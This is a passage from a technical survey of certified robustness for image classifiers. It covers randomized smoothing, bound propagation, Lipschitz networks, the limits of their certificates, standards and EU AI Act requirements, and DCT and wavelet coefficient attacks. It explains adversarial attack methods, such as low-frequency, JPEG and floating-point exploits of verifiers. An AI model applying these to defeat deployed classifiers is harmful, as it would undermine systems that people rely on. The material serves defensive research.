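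Mangal and colleagues consider training with Lipschitz bounds perhaps the most promising route to certified models. They argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't conflict in theory, provided that images with different labels are far enough apart. Suppose a classifier scores each label by minus the distance from the input to the nearest possible image with that label. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, the right label leads by at least 2r, which certifies a radius of r. But building this classifier requires knowing the label of every possible image. The argument therefore shows that a good network could exist, but not that training will find one. Dhar and colleagues note that LOT and SLL often lose clean accuracy on high-resolution images.

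### How the methods compare

The table gives recent results. The smoothing figures come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, and the bound propagation figures come from Ladner and colleagues. The figures for Lipschitz designs come from Dhar and colleagues and are the better of the LOT and SLL results in each case.

| | Randomized smoothing | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
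|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per image | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | under a second to over 1,000 seconds | one run |
| Networks | any, including very large ones | mostly small or medium | only those built from constrained layers |
| Usual norm | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.8% at 0.5, 46.6% at 1.0 | 66.0% at 2/255, 35.5% at 8/255 | 49.9% at 0.5, 24.9% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 | no full figure; 28.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255 | 50.9% at 0.5, 39.1% at 1.0 |

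The Lipschitz column needs the most caution. Dhar and colleagues tested every method at two noise levels, so the column's results are not for plain Lipschitz networks, which need no noise. For ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, they report 0% at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, while Cohen and colleagues certified 49% in the same setting.

HyCAS combines Lipschitz layers with internal randomness and reaches a certified accuracy of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Its certificate uses a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 for the whole network because each block is at most 2-Lipschitz. But the bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so the bound for ten blocks is 1,024. One of the HyCAS paper's propositions also gives the constant for a single part of a block as both 4 and at most 2. Until someone resolves these problems, the HyCAS figures are weak evidence of what Lipschitz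 methods can certify.

ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures become easier to compare after conversion. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255, so smoothing certifies 62.8% of images at a slightly larger budget than the one at which bound propagation certifies 66.0%. The two are about equally good there. Smoothing's 46.6% at a radius of 1.0 covers 4.6/255, and a budget of 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74, beyond the radii that Hedayatnia and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

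The √n barrier suggests that smoothing should do badly in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, and measured in grey levels, it does. The 64% of images certified at a radius of 1.0 are protected against a change of only two thirds of a level in every value. Protection against a whole level needs a radius of 1.52. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 40% at a radius of 2.0, so at least 40% of their test images are certified for an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Bound propagation certifies 28.4% at the same budget on TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and only 200 classes. The datasets differ, and 100 images is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that being able to use a very large network can make up for much of the loss from the barrier, at least at tiny budgets.

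The drawback of smoothing is the computation it requires. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually certify only 1% of them. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

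Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the runs with a calculation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, work out how noise would spread its scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. But their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not any difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation assumes that the noise is small, but on a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14, while the image's length is at most about 55. A radius computed this way may be a good estimate, but it is proven only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

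## What a certificate states and what it leaves open

A full randomized smoothing certificate states roughly that the smoothed classifier built from this network with noise σ = 0.5 labels every image within an ℓ2 distance of 1.16 of this image "cat", and that the sampling behind this claim has at most a 0.1% probability of failing. Anyone who relies on the certificate has to check the model, the image, the set of perturbations and the confidence level.

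### Model, image, set and confidence

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the network's most common label over noisy copies of the image. The network itself may still change its label after a tiny perturbation. An operator who certifies the smoothed classifier in testing, but then runs the network once per image to save time, has no guarantee. The noise also has to be unpredictable. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the network and the clean image, but not the random noise drawn for that query. Bound propagation certifies the network itself, but only in the exact form the verifier received. If engineers later retrain the network or round its parameters to eight bits, they need a new proof.

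A certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one image. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists as a drawback of such local guarantees that they do not extend to other samples in the dataset (ISO/IEC, 2023). If 6,000 of 10,000 test images have certificates, those are 6,000 separate guarantees, none of which is about a new photograph.

The set depends on the norm. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general conversion for images with n values: a radius r in ℓp covers an ℓq budget of

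r × min( 1, n^(1/q − 1/p) ).

A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers every ℓ1 change of up to 1.16, but ℓ∞ changes only up to 1.16/√n, where n is the number of pixel values in the image. It is unlikely to cover even a slight rotation, which can change the image by far more than 1.16 in ℓ2 distance.

The 0.1% applies to each run of the procedure. If an operator certifies 50,000 images, about 50 of the vote shares may be overestimates, though not all of these will lead to false certificates. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. If an attacker can resubmit the same borderline image 1,000 times, with new noise each time, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An operator can prevent this by storing the first result for each image, but an attacker could get round that by changing a single pixel slightly. Limiting the number of attempts also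 makes the attack harder.

### Stable and wrong

Zargarbashi and colleagues computed certificates for ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, a standard network, one in five certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 is for a wrong label. The table also covers other radii and a larger model that combines a denoiser with a vision transformer. All figures are percentages, and "wrong" is the share of certificates that are for a wrong label.

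| Radius | ResNet-50: certified | certified and right | wrong | Transformer: certified | certified and right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79 | 60.00 | 24 | 91.81 | 59.42 | 35 |
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 17 | 78.96 | 55.23 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 13 | 68.44 | 51.60 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 45.54 | 41.12 | 10 | 59.77 | 48.19 | 19 |

Predictions with a larger certified radius are more often right, but this is an empirical pattern that no theorem supports. The pattern also differs between models. At a certified radius of 0.75, the transformer's predictions are wrong about twice as often as ResNet-50's.

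The share of certified images is a poor way to compare models. At a radius of 0.5, the transformer certifies 13.8 percentage points more images than ResNet-50, but only 4.0 of those points come from correct predictions. The other 9.8 come from wrong predictions that an attacker cannot change within that radius.

Cullen and colleagues give an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every image, with a vote share of 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and a runner-up share of 0.25, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34, but on a test set with a thousand equally common classes the classifier is right 0.1% of the time.

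### An attacked image can have a certificate

Researchers usually compute certificates around clean test images, but an operator receives an image z that someone may already have altered, and can only compute the certificate around z. Cullen and colleagues point out that z may lie well inside the region of a wrong label, and then the wrong label is certified too. An operator therefore cannot use a certificate to tell clean images from attacked ones.

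Suppose the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is flat, and a clean cat picture lies 0.6 away from it. An attacker who moves the picture 1.1 towards the boundary puts it 0.5 past the boundary, where the model answers "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5.

But the attacker had to change the image by much more than 0.5. In general, if the clean image x has a certified radius R, and the received image z has a different label and a certified radius r, the two certified balls cannot overlap, because no image has two labels. So the attacker must have changed the image by at least R + r. Even if x has no certificate, the change must have been larger than r, since otherwise x would lie inside the ball around z and have the same label.

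The guarantee is useful exactly when the clean image lies within the certified radius of the received image, z. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the attacker's change is at most ε and z has a certificate for ε, the model gives z the same label it would have given the clean image. They conclude that z is not an adversarial example. Somebody may still have tampered with z, but without changing the label.

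Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the budget, so the two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a defender can count on attackers to do so. A defender can't count on it for most of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe, because those attackers may submit images that differ greatly from any clean one. Cullen and colleagues' claim that a certificate implies no inherent security is therefore fair for an open upload form, but too strong where something else limits the change, such as a person comparing the received image with the original.

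The check around z also has to cover every clean image from which the attacker could have reached z, a set that Zargarbashi and colleagues call the inverse ball. For ℓp budgets this set has the same shape as the perturbation set, but for multiplicative budgets on wavelet coefficients it does not. If an attacker may scale a coefficient by up to 10%, a clean value of 100 can become 90. A defender who allows 10% around 90 checks only 81 to 99 and misses the clean value. The correct range is from 90/1.1 to 90/0.9, or about 82 to 100.

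Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. If the system displays a radius of 0.6, an attacker knows that smaller changes won't work and can start searching beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This seems sensible, but the harm it prevents is limited. Knowing the radius saves the attacker some searching but doesn't change how far away the nearest adversarial image is, and a white-box attacker can compute the radius anyway.

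They argue more broadly that certificates may amount to "security theater", because an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. They consider the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and answer that complacency could outweigh that improvement. They support this with an analogy to privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising, but cite no case in which a certificate misled someone, so the size of this effect is unknown.

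### Refusing to answer

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of certification. During training, developers can include a certifier in the loss, which makes the finished network easier to certify. After training, they can measure certified accuracy on test images. Once the model is in use, the system can try to certify each image it receives and, if that fails, refuse to answer or call a human.

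They consider certification useful mainly when combined with certified training, because certifying an ordinary network after training takes too long for live use, while a Lipschitz-bounded network can supply a certificate with every prediction.

A system that refuses to answer without a certificate either returns the label of the clean image or abstains, whatever an attacker does within the budget. Based on the ResNet-50 figures, a system with a required radius of 0.25 would answer on 64.91% of clean photographs. It would be right on 53.61% of all clean photographs and wrong on 11.30%.

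An attacker with a budget of 0.25 cannot change any of these labels, but can cause refusals. With smoothing, moving an image by 0.25 can reduce its certified radius by up to 0.25, so only images that start with a radius of at least 0.5, twice the attacker's budget, are sure to get an answer after the attack, apart from sampling error. The share of right answers guaranteed under attack is therefore 47.62%, the figure for a radius of 0.5.

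Mangal and colleagues note that attackers can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful. If people review every refusal, an attacker might also overload them.

The attacker can also increase the number of wrong answers without changing any labels. The system refuses some clean images that have a wrong label because their radius is below 0.25. The attacker can move such an image deeper into the region of the wrong label until its radius reaches 0.25 and the system accepts it. In the worst case, this could raise the share of wrong answers from 11.30% to 18.79%, which is the share of images with a wrong label certified at radius 0. The share could be slightly higher if undecided images pass as well.

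### Guarantees for each image and guarantees on average

A smoothing certificate is pointwise, which means that its 0.1% error probability holds for every image, however unusual. A marginal guarantee only limits the average error rate over many images. Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a marginal guarantee in return for speed. Their method, ProxC, replaces the smoothing certificate with a threshold on the network's confidence score, which they set as follows:

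1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images from the same source as the images that the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one and note which images fail.
3. Add noise once to each image and record the score that the network gives to the image's label.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that only a small enough share of images both exceed and fail to get a certificate for.

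In use, a vote over 50 noisy copies determines the label. The system approves the label if its score on one more noisy copy exceeds the threshold. The certification step takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, and the whole prediction takes 51 instead of 2,000.

The share allowed in step 4 depends on the radius r. An attack can raise the rate of false approvals, so to keep it below 5% on attacked images, the rate on clean calibration images has to stay below

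Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.41% for 0.5 and 0.083% for 0.75. The method also counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so at a radius of 0.75 it needs about 1,200 calibration images even if it never approves one falsely. With 500, it cannot approve anything. A variant that runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this problem and approves 38.9% of photographs at 0.75 with the transformer.

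The table compares the methods on ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14. In the fallback version, the system runs the full certificate on every image that the threshold rejects.

| | Guarantee | Approved (%) | False approvals (%) | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | pointwise | 70.06 | – | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | marginal | 56.11 | 2.29 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | marginal | 72.35 | 2.29 | 829 |

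The fallback version's apparent 2.29-point advantage over the full certificate consists entirely of false approvals, which are images that the full certificate would have refused. The full certificate is incomplete, so some of these images may be robust, and 2.29% probably overestimates the real error rate.

The 5% limit is a percentage of all images, not of approved images. ProxC alone approves 56.11% of images, so 2.29% of all images is 4.1% of approvals, and the permitted 5% could be almost 9% of them. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can exceed it. With the transformer at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

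The errors can also be concentrated in one class. If a rare class makes up 1% of the images, ProxC could falsely approve every image in it and stay within the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which clean images arrive, but most of the attackers in earlier chapters can choose their own starting image. Such an attacker could look for images that ProxC falsely approves and submit only those. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the full certificate.

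Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a fast pointwise alternative, LipNeXt, a very large Lipschitz-bounded network that needs one run per image and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the same radius. ProxC reaches 48.53%, counting only approved images with the right label. For a system that faces attackers who choose their own images, LipNeXt's pointwise guarantee is probably more useful despite the lower figure.

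### From test images to new ones

Certified accuracy on a test set can support a conclusion about accuracy on unseen images, but only on average. Mangal and colleagues prove that if new images come from the same source as the test images, accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least the expected certified accuracy. Their proof assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. The MNIST digits that people could redraw within a budget of 0.4 violate this assumption.

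The expected value differs from the measured one because the test set is a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With n test images, it gives with 95% confidence

expected certified accuracy ≥ measured certified accuracy − √( ln 20 / 2n ).

The correction subtracts 1.2 points for 10,000 test images, 2.7 points for 2,048 and 12.2 points for 100. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,048 ImageNet photographs, so their 56.08% supports a claim of about 53.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues measured 74% on 100 photographs, which supports a claim of only about 62%. For smoothing, sampling errors can lower these figures by up to another 0.1 point. The corrections are valid only if the developers did not use the test images to choose or tune the model.

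Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, derive a bound that needs no test set. It limits the error on unseen images, under any perturbation within a certified radius, by the error on the training images plus a penalty. In the version without perturbations, the penalty is

4 √( (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ),

where m is the number of training images, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training has moved the network's parameters from a distribution chosen beforehand. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the penalty is below 1 only if KL is below about 3,100. A penalty of 1 means an error limit of at least 100%, which is no limit at all. For large networks a held-out test set will usually give a much better figure. The theory is more useful as a guide to training, and Jin and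 colleagues use it to justify a penalty on the operator norms of the layers.

None of these averages is guaranteed to hold if the source of the images changes. If a share t of new images comes from a new source, certified accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − t) times its old value. With a certified accuracy of 53.4% and t = 10%, that lower limit is 48%. If all the images come from a new camera, the old figure gives no lower limit.

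Pointwise certificates remain valid, because their proofs make no assumption about the source of the image. An operator who certifies each image as it arrives still knows that small changes cannot alter its predicted label. But predicted labels may be wrong much more often than in testing, and the certificates would not reveal this. A marginal guarantee no longer holds, though Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest restoring it by running the full certificate on a few recent images, which need no labels, and setting a new threshold.

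### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10⁸. Adding the same numbers in another order, as 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸), gives 1. A network performs millions of additions, and different graphics cards and software libraries may order them differently.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding can make a program overestimate the certified radius, and describes attacks that exploit this in several well-known certification methods. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a sound fix in general, and choosing the margin is error-prone. The paper instead proposes interval arithmetic in which the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every step, so the true value always lies between them.

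Randomized smoothing has the further problem that its proof assumes adding noise to two nearby images can produce exactly the same noisy images. After rounding, some sums of pixel value and noise may be possible for one image but not the other, and a classifier could use this difference to tell the images apart. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which the usual procedure produces wrong certificates, and gives a corrected procedure.

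Careful rounding in the verifier may not be enough to make a certificate hold for the network in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network's output in exact arithmetic and bounding its actual output on a given machine. They built networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, so the verifier's analysis may not match their behavior in use. The sum above could trigger such a change, since it is 1 on one machine and 0 on another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

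These networks were designed to deceive, and a company that trains its own network is unlikely to create such a switch by accident. The result matters most to someone who buys a network from a supplier and relies on a certificate to check it. For other users, rounding is probably a much smaller risk than a badly chosen perturbation set.

The verification competition VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the property's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove the property for the original set while another found a counterexample just outside it, and both contradictory answers would be correct. Now the input has to lie exactly inside the set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version, and the output has to violate the property exactly. If the output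 violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise tools that reported a proof.

The new rule makes the results reproducible but does not settle the underlying question. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so in borderline cases its result can differ from that of the exact arithmetic many proofs assume, or from the result on another machine.

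### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the EU AI Act require

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Under the standard, statistics can be enough to demonstrate that a system keeps its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Developers who follow the standard must define the network's domain, the set of inputs it should handle, by clear attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum face size of 40 × 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face being visible. To prove that the network still performs well on noisy inputs, developers must also state a stability property, which specifies how far the input can vary without changing the output. A certificate at a fixed ε shows whether the output is stable within that limit, and a certified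 radius is a lower bound on how far the stability extends.

A certificate therefore fits the standard's idea of a stability proof, but it does not define the domain. A list of certified test photographs does not specify how small or badly lit a face may be. The developers must also justify their choice of ε and decide what share of images needs a certificate.

The EU AI Act is less specific about methods and covers more threats. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems, a legal category based on what a system is used for, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article separates resilience to errors and faults from cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, along with training data tampering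 and confidentiality breaches. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate.

A certificate could serve as evidence under Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that a provider has taken measures against one type of attack, though the article does not require a mathematical proof. A certificate does not detect attacks or protect against poisoned training data. It also covers little of what *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data.

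The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the delay should allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins. Until then, a provider who reports a certified accuracy of 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 has no official figure to compare it with.

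## Whether robustness to pixel budgets covers coefficient budgets

The conversion constants give the coefficient budget that a pixel certificate is guaranteed to cover. A network could still resist coefficient attacks far outside its pixel set, but measurements of how often trained networks do so are mostly discouraging. A defender who expects coefficient attacks should therefore certify coefficient budgets directly. This is easy for some coefficient budgets, but nobody has a workable method for others.

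### Training on one budget and testing on another

In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020), Awasthi, Yu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks on pixels and another against ℓ∞ attacks on DCT coefficients. Both attacks had a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255. To attack the coefficients, they put two fixed layers in front of the network, a DCT and its inverse, and ran projected gradient descent on the values between them.

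| Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | Under pixel attack (%) | Under DCT attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel attacks | 80.24 | 44.02 | 27.30 |
| DCT attacks | 74.92 | 11.80 | 51.92 |

With an orthonormal DCT, most of the DCT set lies outside the pixel set, because changing every coefficient by 0.06 with random signs moves about a third of the pixel values by more than 0.06. The pixel-trained network loses about 17 points when the attacker switches to coefficients, and the DCT-trained network loses 40 when the attacker switches to pixels.

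The network's gradient offers a likely explanation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small attack raises the loss by about

ε‖g‖₁ for a pixel budget, and ε‖Wg‖₁ for a coefficient budget,

where W is the transform. Training against pixel attacks reduces ‖g‖₁, which favours gradients that depend on few pixels. A gradient of size 1 at a single pixel has ‖g‖₁ = 1, but with a 32 × 32 DCT it has ‖Wg‖₁ = 26.5, so the coefficient attacker gains 26.5 times as much. A gradient that is equal at all 1,024 pixels of a channel is 32 times better for the pixel attacker. Few gradients are this extreme, but a network that has become safer in one basis can easily have become more vulnerable in the other.

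For ℓ2 budgets the corresponding quantities are ‖g‖₂ and ‖Wg‖₂, which are equal. Consistent with this, a CIFAR-10 network trained on several attacks at once kept 71.27% accuracy under ℓ2 pixel attacks and 71.24% under ℓ2 DCT attacks. On MNIST the figures were 71.8% and 84.5%. But the two perturbation sets are identical there too, even after clipping, so the true robust accuracies must be equal and the DCT attack must have missed many adversarial images. This may be because the attack clips pixel values only at the end, which cancels much of the change on a mostly black image. The DCT column in the table above may therefore also overstate robustness.

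Training against both kinds of attack helps. Awasthi and colleagues used six attacks, with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets on pixels and on coefficients. For each batch of images, the program picks one attack at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and it regularly raises the weights of attacks that still cause a high loss. The resulting network was 80.7% accurate on clean images, 39.1% under ℓ∞ pixel attacks and 42.3% under ℓ∞ DCT attacks. Compared with a network trained against only one of these two ℓ∞ attacks, it does somewhat worse on that attack but much better on the other. Training took 9.5 hours instead of about 7.7.

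### Low-frequency and JPEG attacks

A perturbation within a pixel budget can still defeat a defence if its frequencies differ from those of the perturbations used in training. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition, all of which relied on the same adversarially trained network. They set a pixel budget of 16/255 and kept only the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 DCT frequencies, about 18%. Against these attacks, the defended network was roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one, and the winning entry's denoiser added no protection.

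Keeping the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies worked less well, so the low frequencies mattered, not just the smaller search space. The restriction brought no benefit against undefended networks.

This failure comes from the training, not from pixel budgets. A sound certificate for 16/255 would cover every such image within the budget, whatever its frequencies. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because the network learns only from the perturbations that the training attack produces. Removing frequencies from a perturbation already at the pixel limit can push some pixels past it, so an attacker has to check the budget again afterwards.

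On CIFAR-10 the restriction only weakened the attack. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' network with a pixel budget of 8/255. The error rates in the table include the 12.9% of images that the network mislabels without any attack.

| DCT frequencies kept per channel | Share of all frequencies (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100 | 54.6 |
| 16 × 16 | 25 | 46.4 |
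| 8 × 8 | 6.3 | 37.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6 | 26.5 |

With 1.6% of the frequencies, the attacker still causes about a third of the additional errors that an unrestricted attacker causes.

The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues sets its budget on coefficients. It converts the image to JPEG's colour space, applies the DCT to small blocks, searches for the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget on the coefficients, rounds the coefficients as JPEG does and converts the result back to pixels. Ordinary methods for making networks more robust barely helped against it. AugMix raised a standard network's score from 15.8 to 28.6 against artificial fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but left it at 1.8 against the JPEG attack. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score against the JPEG attack only from 1.8 to 1.9.

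Adversarial training against ℓ2 pixel attacks improved the JPEG score substantially. This fits the theory, since an ℓ2 budget on pixels is also an ℓ2 budget on DCT coefficients, apart from the colour conversion. Networks trained on the JPEG attack itself had up to 72.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 on the attack's own scale, and 1.1% at a budget of 2.

### Are adversarial perturbations mostly high-frequency?

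Many early defences blurred or compressed images on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are fine-grained noise. Maiya and colleagues tested this assumption by computing which DCT frequencies of a perturbation most affect a network's output. For CIFAR-10 networks, these were high frequencies after normal training and lower ones after adversarial training. For ImageNet networks, they were low to middle frequencies after either kind of training.

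Sharma and colleagues attributed the difference between the datasets to CIFAR-10's small images, which can contain only a few frequencies. But when Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs and trained new networks on them, they found that image size did not account for the pattern. Image content seems to matter more.

They also trained 64 networks per dataset, each against perturbations of a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. Each network did well against attacks at its own frequency. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower range.

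The frequencies an attack targets depend on the network as well as the dataset. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images without their high frequencies. It labelled 92.03% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% under a pixel attack of 8/255, because the attack had shifted to the low frequencies that the network relied on. An adversarially trained network also relied mainly on low frequencies, but it still labelled 51.69% correctly under attack. Filtering out high frequencies therefore doesn't make a network robust, and a white-box attacker will look for whichever frequencies the network is sensitive to.

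Whether low-frequency changes are visible depends on their size. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at 16/255, but Maiya and colleagues did not at 4/255 on ImageNet.

These experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards. The 2025 coefficient attacks described earlier, *FABLE*, *T-MLA* and *DCT-Shield*, target weather forecasting models, image compression models and image editing tools. They confirm that attackers can perturb coefficients, but they don't show whether a classifier with the best current pixel defences would do better than the 27.3% in the first table.

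### Verifying a box of coefficients

Bound propagation needs a small change to handle coefficient budgets. If u is the list of coefficients, the classifier computes F(Wᵀu). The inverse transform Wᵀ is a linear layer, so the verifier can treat it as part of the network and take u as the input. An ℓ∞ budget on coefficients is then a box around Wx, which existing tools accept. Awasthi and colleagues built such layers to attack a network, and the same construction works for proofs.

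The two-input network used earlier to explain bound propagation shows the difference. It has

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and margin = 0.25 − max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0).

Around the input (0.5, 0.5) it has a proof for pixel changes of up to 0.1, with a smallest margin of 0.05. Its Haar coefficients are s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so

z₁ = √2 s − 1 and z₂ = √2 d.

An attacker who raises s and d by 0.1 each produces the input (0.641, 0.5). Both z₁ and z₂ are then 0.141, and the margin is

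0.25 − 0.141 − 0.141 ≈ −0.03.

The network is robust to a pixel budget of 0.1 but not to a coefficient budget of 0.1. For a coefficient budget of ε, the smallest margin is 0.25 − 2√2 ε, so the largest safe budget is about 0.088.

The certified budget also depends on where the verifier applies the inverse transform. If it first computes a separate interval for each pixel, the intervals don't record that both pixels depend on the same coefficients. Each pixel may then move by up to √2 ε and each of z₁ and z₂ by up to 2√2 ε, so the method certifies only ε < 0.044, no better than converting an interval proof for pixels. If the verifier instead multiplies the inverse transform into the network's first layer, the intervals for z₁ and z₂ are exact and the method certifies the full 0.088.

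Linear relaxation avoids this problem because it works backwards from the output. Suppose it has a lower bound of v·x' + b on the margin, and coefficient k may change by up to ε_k. The smallest value of the bound is

v·x + b − ( ε₁|(Wv)₁| + ε₂|(Wv)₂| + … + εₙ|(Wv)ₙ| ).

Only the last term differs from the pixel version, but the verifier also has to recompute the bounds on the hidden neurons for the new set. Since each coefficient has its own ε_k, the formula covers separate budgets for each subband as well as multiplicative budgets, where ε_k is μ times the size of the clean coefficient.

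The verifier can include clipping too, because limiting a value z to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing

max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0),

which takes two ReLU neurons per pixel. Neither neuron causes much trouble unless the pixel is close to black or white.

Size is a bigger obstacle. The inverse DCT of one 224 × 224 channel has about 2.5 billion entries when written as a matrix, although a program can avoid building this matrix by transforming the rows and then the columns. The verifier's usual limits on network size also apply. A network trained for pixel certificates will probably get poor results on coefficient boxes, for the same reason that the pixel-trained network did badly under DCT attacks. Its developers would have to train it with the inverse transform already in place.

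### ℓ2 certificates transfer unchanged

Randomized smoothing needs no change at all for ℓ2 budgets. If the noise η has covariance σ²I, then Wη has covariance

W(σ²I)Wᵀ = σ²WWᵀ = σ²I.

Equal noise on the pixels is therefore equal noise on the coefficients, so the votes and the certified radius are the same for both.

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ budget also shrinks the radius by the same factor for coefficients as for pixels. To cover the first table's budget of 0.06 per coefficient, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 3.33, far beyond what smoothing achieves on CIFAR-10 without ruining accuracy.

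A multiplicative budget is easy to check against an ℓ2 radius. If each coefficient can change by at most a fraction μ, the ℓ2 norm of the whole change is at most μ‖x‖₂. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 27.7, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 4.2% in every coefficient. The percentage is larger for darker images because their norms are smaller.

For transforms that are not orthonormal, such as biorthogonal wavelets, the operator can add noise of equal variance to the coefficients and then convert to pixels. The smoothing proof works for any function of the noisy values, including the inverse transform followed by the network, so the radius holds for coefficients without any frame bounds. However, the noise variance then differs across pixels, and the network has to be trained to handle this.

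### Projecting onto a subspace

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, found a way to reduce the loss from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Natural images lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Their classifier first projects the image onto such a subspace and ignores the rest:

g(x) = the most common label of f( Π(x + η) ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I),

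where Π is the projection matrix and r is the dimension of the subspace.

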